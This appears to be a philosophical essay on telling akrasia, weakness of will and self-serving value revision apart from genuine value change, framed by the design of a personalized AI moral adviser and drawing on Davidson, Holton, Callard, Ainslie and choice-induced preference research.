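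*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different genres of film. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her, but no method can guarantee to recover how strongly she prefers it. Under a stricter assumption about how she settles down, averaging her past choices also recovers how strong her preferences are. Both versions assume that her true preferences are fixed and that she is discovering them. However, a person who came to like thrillers by watching them could leave the same record of choices as one who discovered a taste for them that she already had.

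*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies users who learn from experience which option works best but misperceive some of the results. Suppose a recipe turns out well 80% of the time and the user notices only three quarters of the successes. She will behave exactly like someone who notices every result and whose recipe succeeds 60% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices cannot do better than chance at telling two such people apart.

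If the bias is instead a tendency to ignore bad news about favourite options, an observer can expose it experimentally by forcing a run of failures on an option the user already thinks highly of. An unbiased user abandons the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The same test can fail to detect the first kind of bias, and nobody yet knows whether passive observation could detect the second. An adviser would struggle to copy the method because it would have to make a person's favourite dishes disappoint her on purpose. The experiment also works only because the researchers have already specified what the bias is.

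### Why an adviser cannot stay neutral

If an adviser drops vegetarianism from the woman's aims after her second month, it treats her as someone whose values changed, whereas if it keeps the aim and continues to remind her, it treats her as someone who lapsed. Economists face the same choice when they judge how well a person has done by her own preferences. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper about people who decide what to find out before they choose, considers cases where their preferences change between those two steps. The earlier preferences seem the right standard if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if illness or parenthood changed her circumstances.

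This is why Lang treats akrasia and value change as exceptions. On most ethical questions, a personalized adviser can stay neutral by taking its values from the user. Even if we reject one philosopher's account of akrasia, we still need some account of it.

Lang thinks it would be self-defeating for designers to let each user choose their adviser's theory of value change. Socrates held that nobody knowingly acts against their better judgment, while the twentieth-century philosopher Donald Davidson held that people sometimes do. Under this approach, a follower of each could have an adviser that shared their view. But the user can later revise anything the adviser takes from them, and the adviser has to judge whether the revision is genuine. If the user revises the theory itself, the adviser must judge the revision by the theory the user wants to replace. If it approves, it gives up the theory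 that gave its approval any authority. Lang extends the argument to any attempt to personalize how an adviser accepts or challenges revisions.

The paradox may be less severe than this suggests. A parliament can use its existing procedure to adopt a new one, and the vote is still valid even if the new procedure would have required a larger majority. But even if changing the theory involves no contradiction, there is a practical reason to make it hard for the user to change. Suppose the vegetarian is converted to Socrates' view just as her host serves the stew. By her new theory, she cannot be eating it against her better judgment, so the adviser has no lapse to point out. If she can change the theory whenever it is inconvenient, she loses the help she asked for.

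The adviser could give some weight to several theories instead of being certain of one. Lang thinks it should leave its models of the user unchanged when the evidence is indecisive. This is prudent but not neutral, because the adviser keeps relying on the user's old values for as long as the doubt lasts.

### Asking the user

The adviser can also ask her what happened, which helps. If she says she was exhausted all month and kept giving in, temptation becomes the better explanation.

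But to use her answer, the adviser needs some view of how her answers relate to her values. The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem allows speech to count as behaviour, so even a policy that includes everything she would ever say is compatible with any reward function. This matters in practice when she disavows a value, because she could use the same words to make an excuse or to report a real change of heart.

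Answers can also vary with how and when someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed what people said about their values. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. The adviser would have to decide which answer to believe, and people can be mistaken about themselves even when their answers never vary.

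"Believe her unless there is a particular reason for doubt" is a sensible rule and probably the right place to start. But using it requires a small theory of value change, because we have to decide what counts as a reason for doubt.

### Learning the distinction from examples

People can tell lapses from changes of heart without defining either. A language model trained on their writing, which includes a huge number of such cases, might be able to tell them apart at least as well as a system built on a philosopher's definitions.

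This would be right if the aim were only to predict what someone will do. But Evans and colleagues point out that a model could predict a smoker's behaviour very well and still miss that she wants to quit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, within a widely used framework, any behaviour that gives every option some chance of being chosen is the best behaviour for some reward function. That function may not be the person's own if she does not make decisions in the way the framework assumes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a reward learned from incomplete data can include a person's beliefs and constraints. If the vegetarian's canteen stopped serving meat-free meals and the adviser didn't know, it might conclude that she had lost interest in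 them.

A better version of the proposal would train the model on people's judgments as well as their behaviour. Novels, advice columns and family quarrels are full of such judgments, like "you didn't change your mind, you gave in". The theorem doesn't count against this approach, because these judgments carry the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks. An adviser that worked would probably get much of its skill this way.

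Judges do not always agree on what counts as a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same conduct differently, and the people who saw the three outings to the cafe and the doughnut shop were almost evenly divided. A model trained on conflicting verdicts will still produce one, and the user may reasonably ask why it classed her choice as a lapse. Lang requires the adviser to answer with the reasons it actually relied on. To judge whether those reasons are good, the user and the designers need some account of what a lapse is, even if nobody wrote one into the program.

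## Akrasia: acting against one's own better judgment

"Akrasia" comes from a Greek word for a lack of power, here over oneself. Aristotle used it mainly for a trait: the akratic person gives in even to temptations that most people master. Modern philosophers more often apply the word to single acts, and many start from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of it, someone acts akratically if she does one thing intentionally, believes she could do another instead, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. Mele (2005), in *Weakness of the Will*, adds that she must actually act freely and must consciously hold the contrary judgment at the time.

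These conditions rule out several people who would look akratic from across the host's table:

| What happens | Why it is not akrasia |
|---|---|
| Ignorance: she takes the meat in the stew for mushrooms | She does not eat meat intentionally |
| Compulsion: she cannot stop herself | She does not act freely |
| Indifference: she says she "ought" to decline, but only means that her friends would think so | The judgment is not her own |
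| A changed mind: she meant to decline this morning and now thinks it better to eat | She no longer holds the judgment |

Whether an act is intentional depends on how the person understands it. In an example of Davidson's from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, a man thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar, but sends one to Margery Eveningstar, who is the same woman. He has done what he thought he shouldn't do, but not akratically, because he didn't know the two were the same person.

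A changed mind is harder to tell from akrasia, because the change can be brief. If the vegetarian smells the stew, decides that eating it would be better, eats it, and returns to her old view at breakfast, she has never acted against the judgment she held at the time. Some philosophers would still call her weak-willed. Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. By his definition, a resolution is an intention formed to withstand a contrary desire that one expects to have later. For example, someone who expects to feel lazy on Tuesday might resolve on Monday to run anyway, then stay in because she feels lazy. In Holton's sense she is weak-willed even if she now thinks that resting is better, but she is akratic only if she still thinks she ought to run.

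### Enkrateia and upholding a value

The opposite of akrasia is enkrateia, acting on one's better judgment despite a contrary desire. Aristotle ranked it below virtue, because a virtuous person would have no contrary desire to overcome. If two vegetarians decline a meat stew, and one has to resist temptation while the other feels none, Aristotle would admire the second more. For a theory of value change, both have succeeded in the same way, by acting on a value they hold.

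Someone can care about a value without struggling to live by it, so struggle is a poor test of whether they care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews research suggesting that people may resist temptation best when their habits keep it from arising. A vegetarian who never walks past the butcher's may therefore show very little self-control and still be strongly attached to her value.

A vegetarian who declines the stew only because she feels sick has not upheld her value. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, describe a similar case. Rosemary judges on religious and moral grounds that she should not have an abortion, but decides to have one. At the clinic she loses her nerve, largely from fear of pain, and leaves. She does what she judged best, but not because she judged it best. Cohen and Handfield compare her to a man who has learned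 to recite pi to 167 places, but whose anxious benefactor takes over his vocal cords by remote control during the contest. The right digits come out, but he has not exercised his ability to recite them. Rosemary would have exercised her ability to act on her judgment only if her intention had causally depended on that judgment.

Effort is also an unreliable sign that someone is acting on their better judgment. In *Value-deflationist self-control*, Koi (2026) describes Jenny, a professional athlete with painful injuries who has decided that it would be best to retire, and can afford to. She keeps training anyway, with a strict diet and sleep schedule. An observer would probably think she was making great sacrifices to uphold her values, but she is acting against her better judgment every day. Koi concludes that self-control can serve any intention, including one the person thinks is mistaken.

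Upholding a value therefore means acting as the value requires because one holds it. This usually goes together with enkrateia, but not always. Suppose the vegetarian concludes that courtesy matters more tonight, but then can't bring herself to eat the meat. If her concern for animals stops her, she has upheld one of her values while acting against her better judgment.

### Socrates and Hare: nobody does it

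In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to him will continue on the one he is following. He rejects what he reports as the common opinion, that many people know what is best and are able to do it, but do something else. On his view, a person who seems to act against her better judgment has made a mistake about what is better. Scholars still dispute what Plato himself thought.

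R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, reached much the same conclusion from a theory of what evaluative judgments are for:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to decline" is to guide conduct.
2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?", and only a command to oneself, such as "Let me decline", can answer that.
3. Someone who accepts the judgment must therefore accept the command.
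4. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out when the time comes, if one can.
5. Someone who could decline and doesn't has therefore not sincerely judged that she ought to.

Hare explained away apparent counterexamples in two ways. He argued that some people are psychologically unable to do what they think they ought to do. He took Medea to be like this when her passions overwhelmed her. Others, he argued, use "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people would think they should do.

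Both kinds of people exist, but they don't seem to account for every case. J. L. Austin imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when there was one for each guest. He could do this without losing control or snatching at the food. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. He could also believe that two portions are too many, rather than merely report other people's opinion.

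The fourth step is the weak one. A judgment can have the function of guiding conduct and sometimes fail to guide it, much as an alarm clock sometimes fails to wake people. Hare was therefore wrong to think that anyone who gave up his conclusion would have to treat "this is best" like "this is the roundest stone here", a description with no special bearing on what one does. If he were right, then whenever a user had a lapse she could have avoided, her adviser would have to infer that she never really thought she ought to resist.

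### Davidson's two kinds of judgment

Davidson wanted to keep a close tie between judgment and action and still admit that akrasia happens. He found three claims plausible that seem unable to be true together:

- **P1.** If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
- **P2.** If she judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.
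- **P3.** People sometimes act akratically.

P1 and P2 together imply that someone who judges it better to decline the stew will never intentionally eat it when she thinks she is free to decline. P3 appears to require that she sometimes does.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish judging an option "better" from judging it "better, all things considered." When the vegetarian deliberates, she judges that declining is better in light of the animal's suffering and that eating is better in light of the taste. She can then judge that declining is better in light of everything she has considered. This is still a judgment about what her reasons support, and concluding outright that declining is better is a further step.

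The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the akratic vegetarian to Hercule Poirot, who may grant that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, she grants that her reasons as a whole favour declining, but her outright conclusion favours eating. Since P2 concerns only outright conclusions, all three claims can be true.

In Davidson's view she has been irrational, though she has not contradicted herself. She has violated what he called the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. The taste is a reason for eating, but in her own judgment she has no reason for eating *rather than declining*, so she can't fully make sense of what she did.

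However, some people seem to reach the outright conclusion and still act against it. Michael Bratman's example is Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam is still waiting for more evidence, as Poirot is. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) objects that Davidson has merely rephrased the problem, and proposes rejecting P2.

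That seems the better course, and Mele explains why P2 can fail. People judge what is best largely by evaluating the things they want, but the strength of a want also depends on things like how near its object is, how vividly they picture it and what they are paying attention to. Mele's example is Jack, who believes it would be better to study for tomorrow's test than to go to a party. He took his desire for fun into account in reaching that belief, but it can still be stronger than his desire to study, because taking a desire into account does not reduce it to the strength it deserves. Davidson's solution may fail, but his point about the missing reason still holds. Jack can explain why he went to the party, but not why going was worth more than studying, since he doesn't think it was.

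### Watson's challenge: weakness or compulsion?

If a want can move a person to act against her judgment, perhaps she cannot resist it. In 1977, two years after *Free Agency*, Watson argued that the usual way of distinguishing weakness from compulsion does not work. Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, quotes his example of a woman who takes a drink that will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. If she is reckless, she accepts the consequences and acts as she judges best. If she is weak, she drinks against her better judgment. If she is compulsive, she does so because she cannot resist.

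Watson challenged the intuitive view that the weak drinker could have resisted and the compulsive one could not. If the weak drinker could have resisted, he asked, why didn't she? She cannot have chosen not to resist, he argued, because making that choice would mean changing her judgment. She cannot have thought resistance too much trouble, because her judgment already implied that it was worth the trouble. If she underestimated the effort it would take, her fault was a mistake rather than weakness. The only explanation left is that she was unable to resist, which makes her look just like the compulsive drinker.

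Watson therefore used a social standard to distinguish weakness from compulsion: the normal degree of self-control we expect people to acquire. The weak drinker falls short of this standard, whereas the compulsive drinker has a desire that even someone who met it would fail to resist.

Mele attacks the first step of the argument with a story about two boys, Alex and Bob, who plan to become blood brothers. Alex judges it best to cut his palm at once and chooses to do so, but when he sees the knife close to his skin, he stops and chooses not to go on for now. He still thinks cutting at once would be best, and he is annoyed with himself for chickening out. If this story makes sense, as it seems to, a person can give up a choice without giving up the judgment behind it. Mele adds that people can weaken a desire by looking away, promising themselves a reward, or picturing a slice of chocolate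 pie as a slab of chewing tobacco. Someone who could have used such a method but didn't was not helpless against the desire.

Watson could ask again why she didn't use it. In *Rational Capacities*, Smith answers by distinguishing a person who has a capacity but fails to exercise it from one who lacks it. As Hieronymi explains it, Smith starts with John, who cannot answer a question in a philosophical argument. In one version, the answer comes to him on the drive home, and he realizes he knew it all along. In another, he has to learn it from papers he reads that night. In the first version, John had the capacity to answer because he would have answered many slightly different questions, asked at slightly different times, and because something in his mind explains all these successes together. By the same test, the vegetarian was able to decline if she would have declined a slightly less fragrant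 stew, the same stew with a vegetarian friend beside her, or an offer made ten minutes later.

Hieronymi objects that this shows only that the person might have done better, not that it was up to her. A man who has a heart attack might not have had one in many similar situations, but that doesn't mean he could have prevented it. The objection is strong against Smith's test alone. The best reply to Watson combines Smith's test with Mele's point. The vegetarian would have declined in most similar situations, and she also knew of something she could do at the table to weaken the pull. The man with the heart attack may have had no such method. The boundary remains vague, since no one can specify how many similar situations are enough. This reply may also not fully explain why she failed to use the method, but that isn't evidence that she was unable to.

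Gorman (2023), in *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, distinguishes the two by the kind of desire the person acts on. A compulsive person acts on a desire only to be rid of it, whereas a weak-willed person would, on reflection, give some weight to what the desire is for. Sam the student (a different Sam from Bratman's drinker) is weak-willed when she goes to a party instead of studying for her exam, because she wants the party even though she ranks it below the exam. Gorman also warns that some apparent compulsions are neither compulsion nor weakness of will. A person who keeps going back to check the oven may be doing what she thinks necessary, because she believes that her building will burn down if she doesn't.

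The distinction between weakness and compulsion matters a great deal when we decide whether to blame someone or how to help her. It matters less when we decide whether her values have changed, because weak and compulsive drinkers both still judge that they should stay sober. An adviser could leave open which kind of drinker she is and still have good reason to keep counting sobriety among the drinker's aims.

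### Ainslie's preference reversal

The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives the nearness of a reward, one of the influences Mele mentions, a mathematical form. He argues that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, the pattern that made joining a gym look worthwhile until it was time to exercise. A standard formula for it is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D the delay until it arrives, k how steeply the person discounts, and V how strongly the reward attracts her now.

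Suppose that the vegetarian will have dinner with her host on day 10, and that eating the stew would be worth 40 to her. On day 13 she fills in her weekly food diary, and the satisfaction of recording a week without meat would be worth 100. She can have only one of these. With k = 1 per day, the two rewards attract her as follows:

| Day | Stew (40 on day 10) | Meatless week (100 on day 13) |
|---|---|---|
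| 0 | 40/11 = 3.6 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 9 | 40/2 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 10 | 40/1 = 40 | 100/4 = 25 |

For nine days she prefers the meatless week. On day 9 she values the two equally, and at dinner she prefers the stew, though she has learned nothing new about animals or stew. If she discounted by a fixed percentage per day, both figures would grow at the same rate as the dates approached, and her preference would never reverse.

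Ainslie thinks that people defend themselves by treating each choice as a prediction of later ones, which is how a personal rule can help. Say the same dinner and the same diary entry come round every week, and she expects to repeat whatever she chooses the first time. If she adds up the discounted rewards for this week and the next eight, giving in is worth 54.4 and holding out 55.1, so she now narrowly prefers the larger reward even at the table. If she counted only eight weeks in total, she would still choose the stew.

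A reversal alone does not show akrasia, because the formula has no term for what she judges best. Two women could both have the figures in the table. One still thinks at dinner that she ought to decline the stew, but eats it anyway. The other comes to think, as the dish gets closer, that eating it is the better choice all round, so she has changed her mind, if only for an hour. Akrasia can also occur without a reversal, since someone who eats the stew may have wanted it more than the meatless week from the start, while thinking all along that she ought to decline it.

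### Callard's two perspectives

Mele and Ainslie both picture someone who compares two goods and feels the wrong one too strongly. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks akrasia involves a deeper division. Lang, who builds his adviser on her account, begins with her distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic conflict. If a visitor has one day in a town with good hiking trails and a fine orchestra, and has time for only one, her conflict is extrinsic. She can love both Beethoven and the hills, and can weigh one against the other. In an intrinsic conflict, the two ways of valuing oppose each other directly, and a person cannot take up both at once, just as she cannot see the duck and the rabbit together in the ambiguous drawing.

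For Callard, the akratic person is in an intrinsic conflict between a dominant perspective, which she endorses when she deliberates, and a subordinate one, which still moves her. From the vegetarian's dominant perspective, the pleasure of eating an animal is not even a weak reason to eat it, but from her subordinate perspective it is a strong one. When she says that she knows better, she speaks from the dominant perspective, but she acts on a reason from the subordinate one.

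Callard departs most clearly from Davidson here. Davidson's vegetarian gives the taste some weight and finds that other reasons outweigh it, whereas Callard's never weighs it at all, so nothing has outweighed it. More deliberation won't help her, because she would again be deliberating only from the dominant perspective. She can act in spite of the conflict, as both akratic and enkratic people try to do, or she can gradually work to end it, which is the task of aspiration.

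The account fits someone who has left an old way of living but is still drawn to it. It fits Jack less well. He values both fun and good grades, sees no opposition between them, weighs them, decides to study and goes to the party. His conflict looks extrinsic, yet his action looks like plain akrasia. Callard could reply that as he leaves the house, he sees the evening in a way that leaves no room for the exam. But then an observer could not tell from what Jack wanted which kind of conflict he was in. Lang suggests that an adviser could rule out akrasia whenever the conflict is extrinsic, and Jack's case is a reason to reject that rule.

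### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn him in. He thinks he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and feels guilty. When slave hunters question him, he lies to protect Jim. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia because Huck acts against his better judgment, but what he does is better than what he judged best.

Hare could reply that Huck's "ought" belongs in inverted commas, because Huck is only repeating what the adults around him think. Huck's case is probably the best one for that reply, since he did learn the principle from them. But people don't usually feel guilty about breaking a rule they merely report. Hare could instead say that Huck was unable to give Jim up, but then Huck would deserve less credit for protecting him than most readers want to give.

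Davidson's definition fits Huck well, but it also implies that he is irrational. Nomy Arpaly disputed this kind of conclusion in 2000. Her example is Emily, who has always thought that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily discounts her growing restlessness and sadness whenever she reconsiders, and finally quits on impulse. The programme does not suit her talents, so she has good reasons to leave, and her feelings respond to these reasons although her judgment does not. For Arpaly, a person's best judgment "is just another belief", and acting against it can be rational if the mistake is in the belief. Alison McIntyre makes a related point about Huck, whose judgment gave weight to Miss Watson's property rights and none to his friendship with Jim.

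Defenders of the traditional view answer that anyone who ignores her own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well. They may be right about the reasoning, but an adviser that always helped people act on their better judgment would have helped Huck hand Jim over.

Watson and Ainslie help less here because they address the strength and timing of a desire, not its merit. More self-control might have enabled Huck to turn Jim in, and nobody wishes he had had it. He also wasn't obviously trading a larger reward for a smaller, earlier one.

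Callard's account is the most illuminating because it allows the subordinate perspective to be the beginning of a new value as well as the remains of an old one. Through his friendship with Jim, Huck may be learning to see what his principles leave out. For this reason, Lang would have an adviser support the dominant perspective by default, but not unconditionally. But the vegetarian's conflict has the same structure. She condemns what she does from her dominant perspective, while a subordinate one moves her to do it, and the structure alone does not show which perspective should prevail.

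We can compare lapses by asking what the pull against the agent's judgment responds to. Cohen and Handfield note that Arpaly's defence of Emily relies on Emily's emotions being a reliable guide to what she would have concluded had she judged well. Huck's reluctance is plausibly like that, because it responds to Jim's kindness and to what would happen to him. The vegetarian's appetite responds to the smell of the meat, and would be just as strong however the animal had lived and died. This difference favours Huck's lapse over the vegetarian's only for an observer who already thinks that kindness is a better reason than smell.

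### What an observer could look for

Suppose the vegetarian has eaten the stew, and her adviser or a friend wants to know whether it was a lapse. Each account suggests different evidence to look for.

| Account | Evidence of akrasia | Evidence of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | None is possible, since he denies that akrasia happens | Whether she could have declined, and whether she holds herself to the rule or only repeats it |
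| Davidson | She can explain why she ate, but not why that was better than declining | She gives a reason that she thinks outweighed the case for declining |
| Watson | Someone with normal self-control would have resisted | The desire would have defeated even such a person, which suggests compulsion |
| Smith | She declines in most similar situations | She gives in however the situation varies, which suggests compulsion |
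| Gorman | On reflection, she gives the pleasure some weight | She wanted only to be rid of the craving, which suggests compulsion |
| Ainslie | She plans to decline, gives in when the dish is near, and soon reverts | She still prefers eating meat when none is near, which suggests a lasting change |
| Callard | She refuses to count the taste as a reason, but it moves her | She openly weighs the taste against the animals' interests |

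Lang also counts the person's feelings afterwards as evidence. Feeling that she has betrayed her own integrity suggests akrasia, while feeling estranged from her old judgment suggests that her values have changed. He treats these signs as defeasible. Huck's guilt, for example, was evidence that he had acted against his better judgment, but it was a poor guide to which of his two perspectives deserved support. Guilt can also outlast the judgment behind it, as in Watson's example of divorce.

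Davidson's question, why she ate rather than declined, is probably the most useful one to ask her, because a person whose values have changed should have some answer and an akratic person should not. Ainslie's evidence is a good check on her reply because it comes from dates and places and doesn't depend on her honesty, although a short-lived change of mind would leave the same pattern. Davidson's question is less useful if the stew has affected her judgment as well as her appetite, since she may then have an answer and believe it.

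## Revising a value to excuse a lapse

Suppose the vegetarian says over her bowl of stew that she now thinks there is nothing wrong with eating meat, and she believes it. She is doing what she now judges best, so she is not akratic and shows no conflict. But if the smell of the stew produced her new opinion, and she will no longer hold it the next morning, most people would hesitate to say that her values have changed. She has revised a value to excuse a lapse. This is the hardest case for an adviser, because someone whose values had really changed would say the same thing just as sincerely.

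### Holton on broken resolutions

Richard Holton's account of weakness of will, first proposed in 1999, can cover this case because it depends on what she intended earlier as well as what she judges now. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton imagines a man who is convinced he should give up meat but keeps eating it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in at the sight of a rare steak, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop, he is akratic but not weak-willed, because he has no resolution to break.

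If the vegetarian resolved this morning to decline any meat, she is in the opposite position, like the runner who stays in because she now thinks resting is better. A person can even be strong-willed in acting against her judgment, as Koi's injured athlete is when she keeps training. Yao explores this possibility in *Strong-willed Akrasia*.

Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant to defeat, so breaking a resolution is not always weak-willed. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water, and drinks after one because the thirst is far worse than expected, is being sensible. It is also not weak-willed to drop a resolution after becoming convinced, even for bad reasons, that it rested on a false premise.

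Holton adds that the conviction must not itself be a rationalization that the tempting desire set off. If the vegetarian drops her resolution because she now thinks that farm animals don't suffer, she is weak-willed when her appetite produced that belief but not when a book did. This seems to describe correctly what is wrong with an excuse, but applying it requires knowing where her new belief came from.

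Holton also argues that to reconsider a resolution fully is to suspend it. Temptation may then overwhelm the person's judgment, corrupt it, or move her to act before she has reached one. He compares full reconsideration to unbolting a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Willpower, in his view, consists mainly in refusing to reconsider. People can still remind themselves of a resolution and the reasons for it, which he calls rehearsal, without reopening the question.

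*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* argues that akrasia is the primary failure and broken resolve a secondary one. An adviser does not have to rank them, but it needs different evidence for each. Akrasia depends on what the person judges now, while weakness of will in Holton's sense depends on what she resolved earlier. The earlier resolution may be easier to establish, since she may have told the adviser about it.

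### What people call weakness of will

Holton originally claimed that his account matched the ordinary idea of weakness of will. Mele disputed this, and May and Holton (2010) tested the claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* They gave each of 97 people one of four stories and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the main character displayed weakness of will.

| Story | Acts against own judgment | Breaks a resolution | Average rating |
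|---|---|---|---|
| Newman eats doughnuts two weeks into a diet | Yes | Yes | 5.57 |
| Christabel has an affair that she planned but thinks wrong | Yes | No | 4.29 |
| Rocky decides to play football though he thinks he shouldn't, then stays away out of fear | No | Yes | 4.19 |
| Kima seduces a colleague and thinks it best to do so | No | No | 3.08 |

Both features raised the ratings, but characters with only one of them averaged close to the neutral midpoint of 4. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary concept is a cluster of features with no simple definition. The stories also differed in other ways, so May and Holton repeated the experiment with 274 students and four versions of one story, about a man deciding whether to skydive. The ratings followed a similar pattern but were about a point lower.

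A third experiment, with 117 students, suggested that moral disapproval also matters. In it, Phil resolves to stay in and read but gives in and goes out with his friends. Ratings were about half a point higher when the friends usually picked fights with immigrant children than when they usually watched a film. *The evaluative nature of the folk concepts of weakness and strength* later found that people fell into groups that applied the concept differently. One group seemed to ignore both resolutions and judgments, perhaps because its members assumed everyone knows deep down that acting morally is best.

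This is a reason for caution when judging whether a change of values is an excuse. A friend who thinks eating meat is wrong may see weakness in a change that a cattle farmer would find sensible. The experiments also don't test the hardest case, in which someone changes their mind about what is best when temptation arrives.

### How temptation changes judgments

Some evidence suggests that temptation changes people's minds. Holton cites work by Karniol and Miller, who ran three studies with 158 third-graders. The children could have a less attractive reward at once or wait for one they preferred. After ten minutes of waiting with the preferred reward in front of them, they valued it less than they had at the start, but only if the two rewards had begun close in value. Children also gave up soonest in the conditions that had most lowered the value of the preferred reward.

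A child's judgment can therefore shift before she gives in, so that she already has a low opinion of the larger reward when she takes the smaller one. But thinking less of a treat is very different from changing one's values. Giving up can also be reasonable. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* found that in several everyday situations, the longer people have waited, the longer they expect the remaining wait to be. Someone who has stood for forty minutes at a stop where buses come every ten minutes may sensibly decide to walk.

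Nisan and Koriat (1984), in *The Effect of Cognitive Restructuring on Delay of Gratification*, asked kindergarten children to choose between a small reward now and a large one later, and then to explain why another child might choose the opposite. Some children who had chosen the small reward changed their minds after thinking of reasons to wait, but thinking of reasons not to wait didn't have a similar effect on those who had chosen the large one. This is some evidence that considering opposing reasons is more likely to change a preference for an immediate reward than a preference for waiting.

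### How choosing changes preferences

Judgments may also shift after the act. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied this with the free-choice paradigm. People rank a set of items, such as fifteen art prints, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. On this account, any merit in the rejected print counts against the choice, so people come to think less of that print.

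In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A simple case with three fruits shows why. Suppose a woman has a fixed order of preference among apples, bananas and cherries, and all six possible orders are equally likely. She then chooses an apple over a banana, which leaves three possible orders:

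1. Apple, banana, cherry
2. Apple, cherry, banana
3. Cherry, apple, banana

Cherry beats banana in two of the three, so we should expect her to choose a cherry over the rejected banana two times in three, even though she likes bananas as much as ever.

Rankings have the same problem because they measure preferences imperfectly. Someone who ranks a print ninth and then chooses it over the seventh probably liked it more all along than its rank indicated, and her next ranking will tend to reflect that. To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh and ninth prints after the first ranking, and the other half only after both rankings. The chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one among students who chose before the second ranking, and 1.75 places among those who chose after it. The difference was not statistically significant,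 and the choice could not have caused the 1.75-place gain because it came after both rankings.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind this criticism is incorrect as stated, though it can be partly repaired. The experimental result still stands, and it also provided a remedy. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that researchers can use people who choose after both ratings as a control group and count only the extra change among people who choose after the first rating but before the second. In other designs, people choose blind, so their choices can't reveal what they already liked.

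With such corrections, choice does seem to change preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, however, found no effect in a large experiment with lotteries for real money. But they deliberately made one lottery in each initial pair obviously better, so people who chose it gave nothing up and had nothing to excuse. The vegetarian does give something up, so the combined studies are probably a better guide to her.

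The effect may be brief. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a study in which people rated the job they had chosen more highly after fifteen minutes, but after ninety minutes their rating was no higher than before the choice. A single lapse at dinner is therefore unlikely to change a moral conviction much. Repeated lapses might change it more, but experiments with a single choice between two prints don't test this.

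### The utilitarian who is told to give more

The best-developed example of a suspicious revision concerns a utilitarian, someone who thinks people ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. In a 2018 paper that Lang quotes, Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a user who has told an artificial moral assistant to apply utilitarian criteria. Its advice is so demanding that he decides utilitarianism is not for him and adopts a milder view. Giubilini and Savulescu treat this as a real revision, because he has learned what his theory implies, found it unacceptable and changed the theory.

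Lang also quotes the philosopher David Sobel, who reports a utilitarian reply that complaints about demandingness reflect a rejection of such theories "rather than justifying" it. If the advice is to give away a large part of one's income, refusing burdens the stranger who goes without the money, often much more than giving would burden the giver. Calling the theory too demanding because of the burden on the giver assumes that this burden deserves extra weight, which utilitarians deny. On this reading, the user has discovered that he wasn't a utilitarian, rather than found a reason to stop being one.

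Lang accepts either reading as legitimate. If the user never was a utilitarian, he was ignorant of his own better judgment, and keeping his money was not akratic. Lang worries about a third possibility, in which the user still judges that he ought to give but moves from "I find this intolerably hard" to "this theory is too demanding" to excuse himself. Lang is suspicious of this move because moral reasons may not depend on how hard they are to follow, and because living up to one's values often requires sacrifices that feel intolerable at the time.

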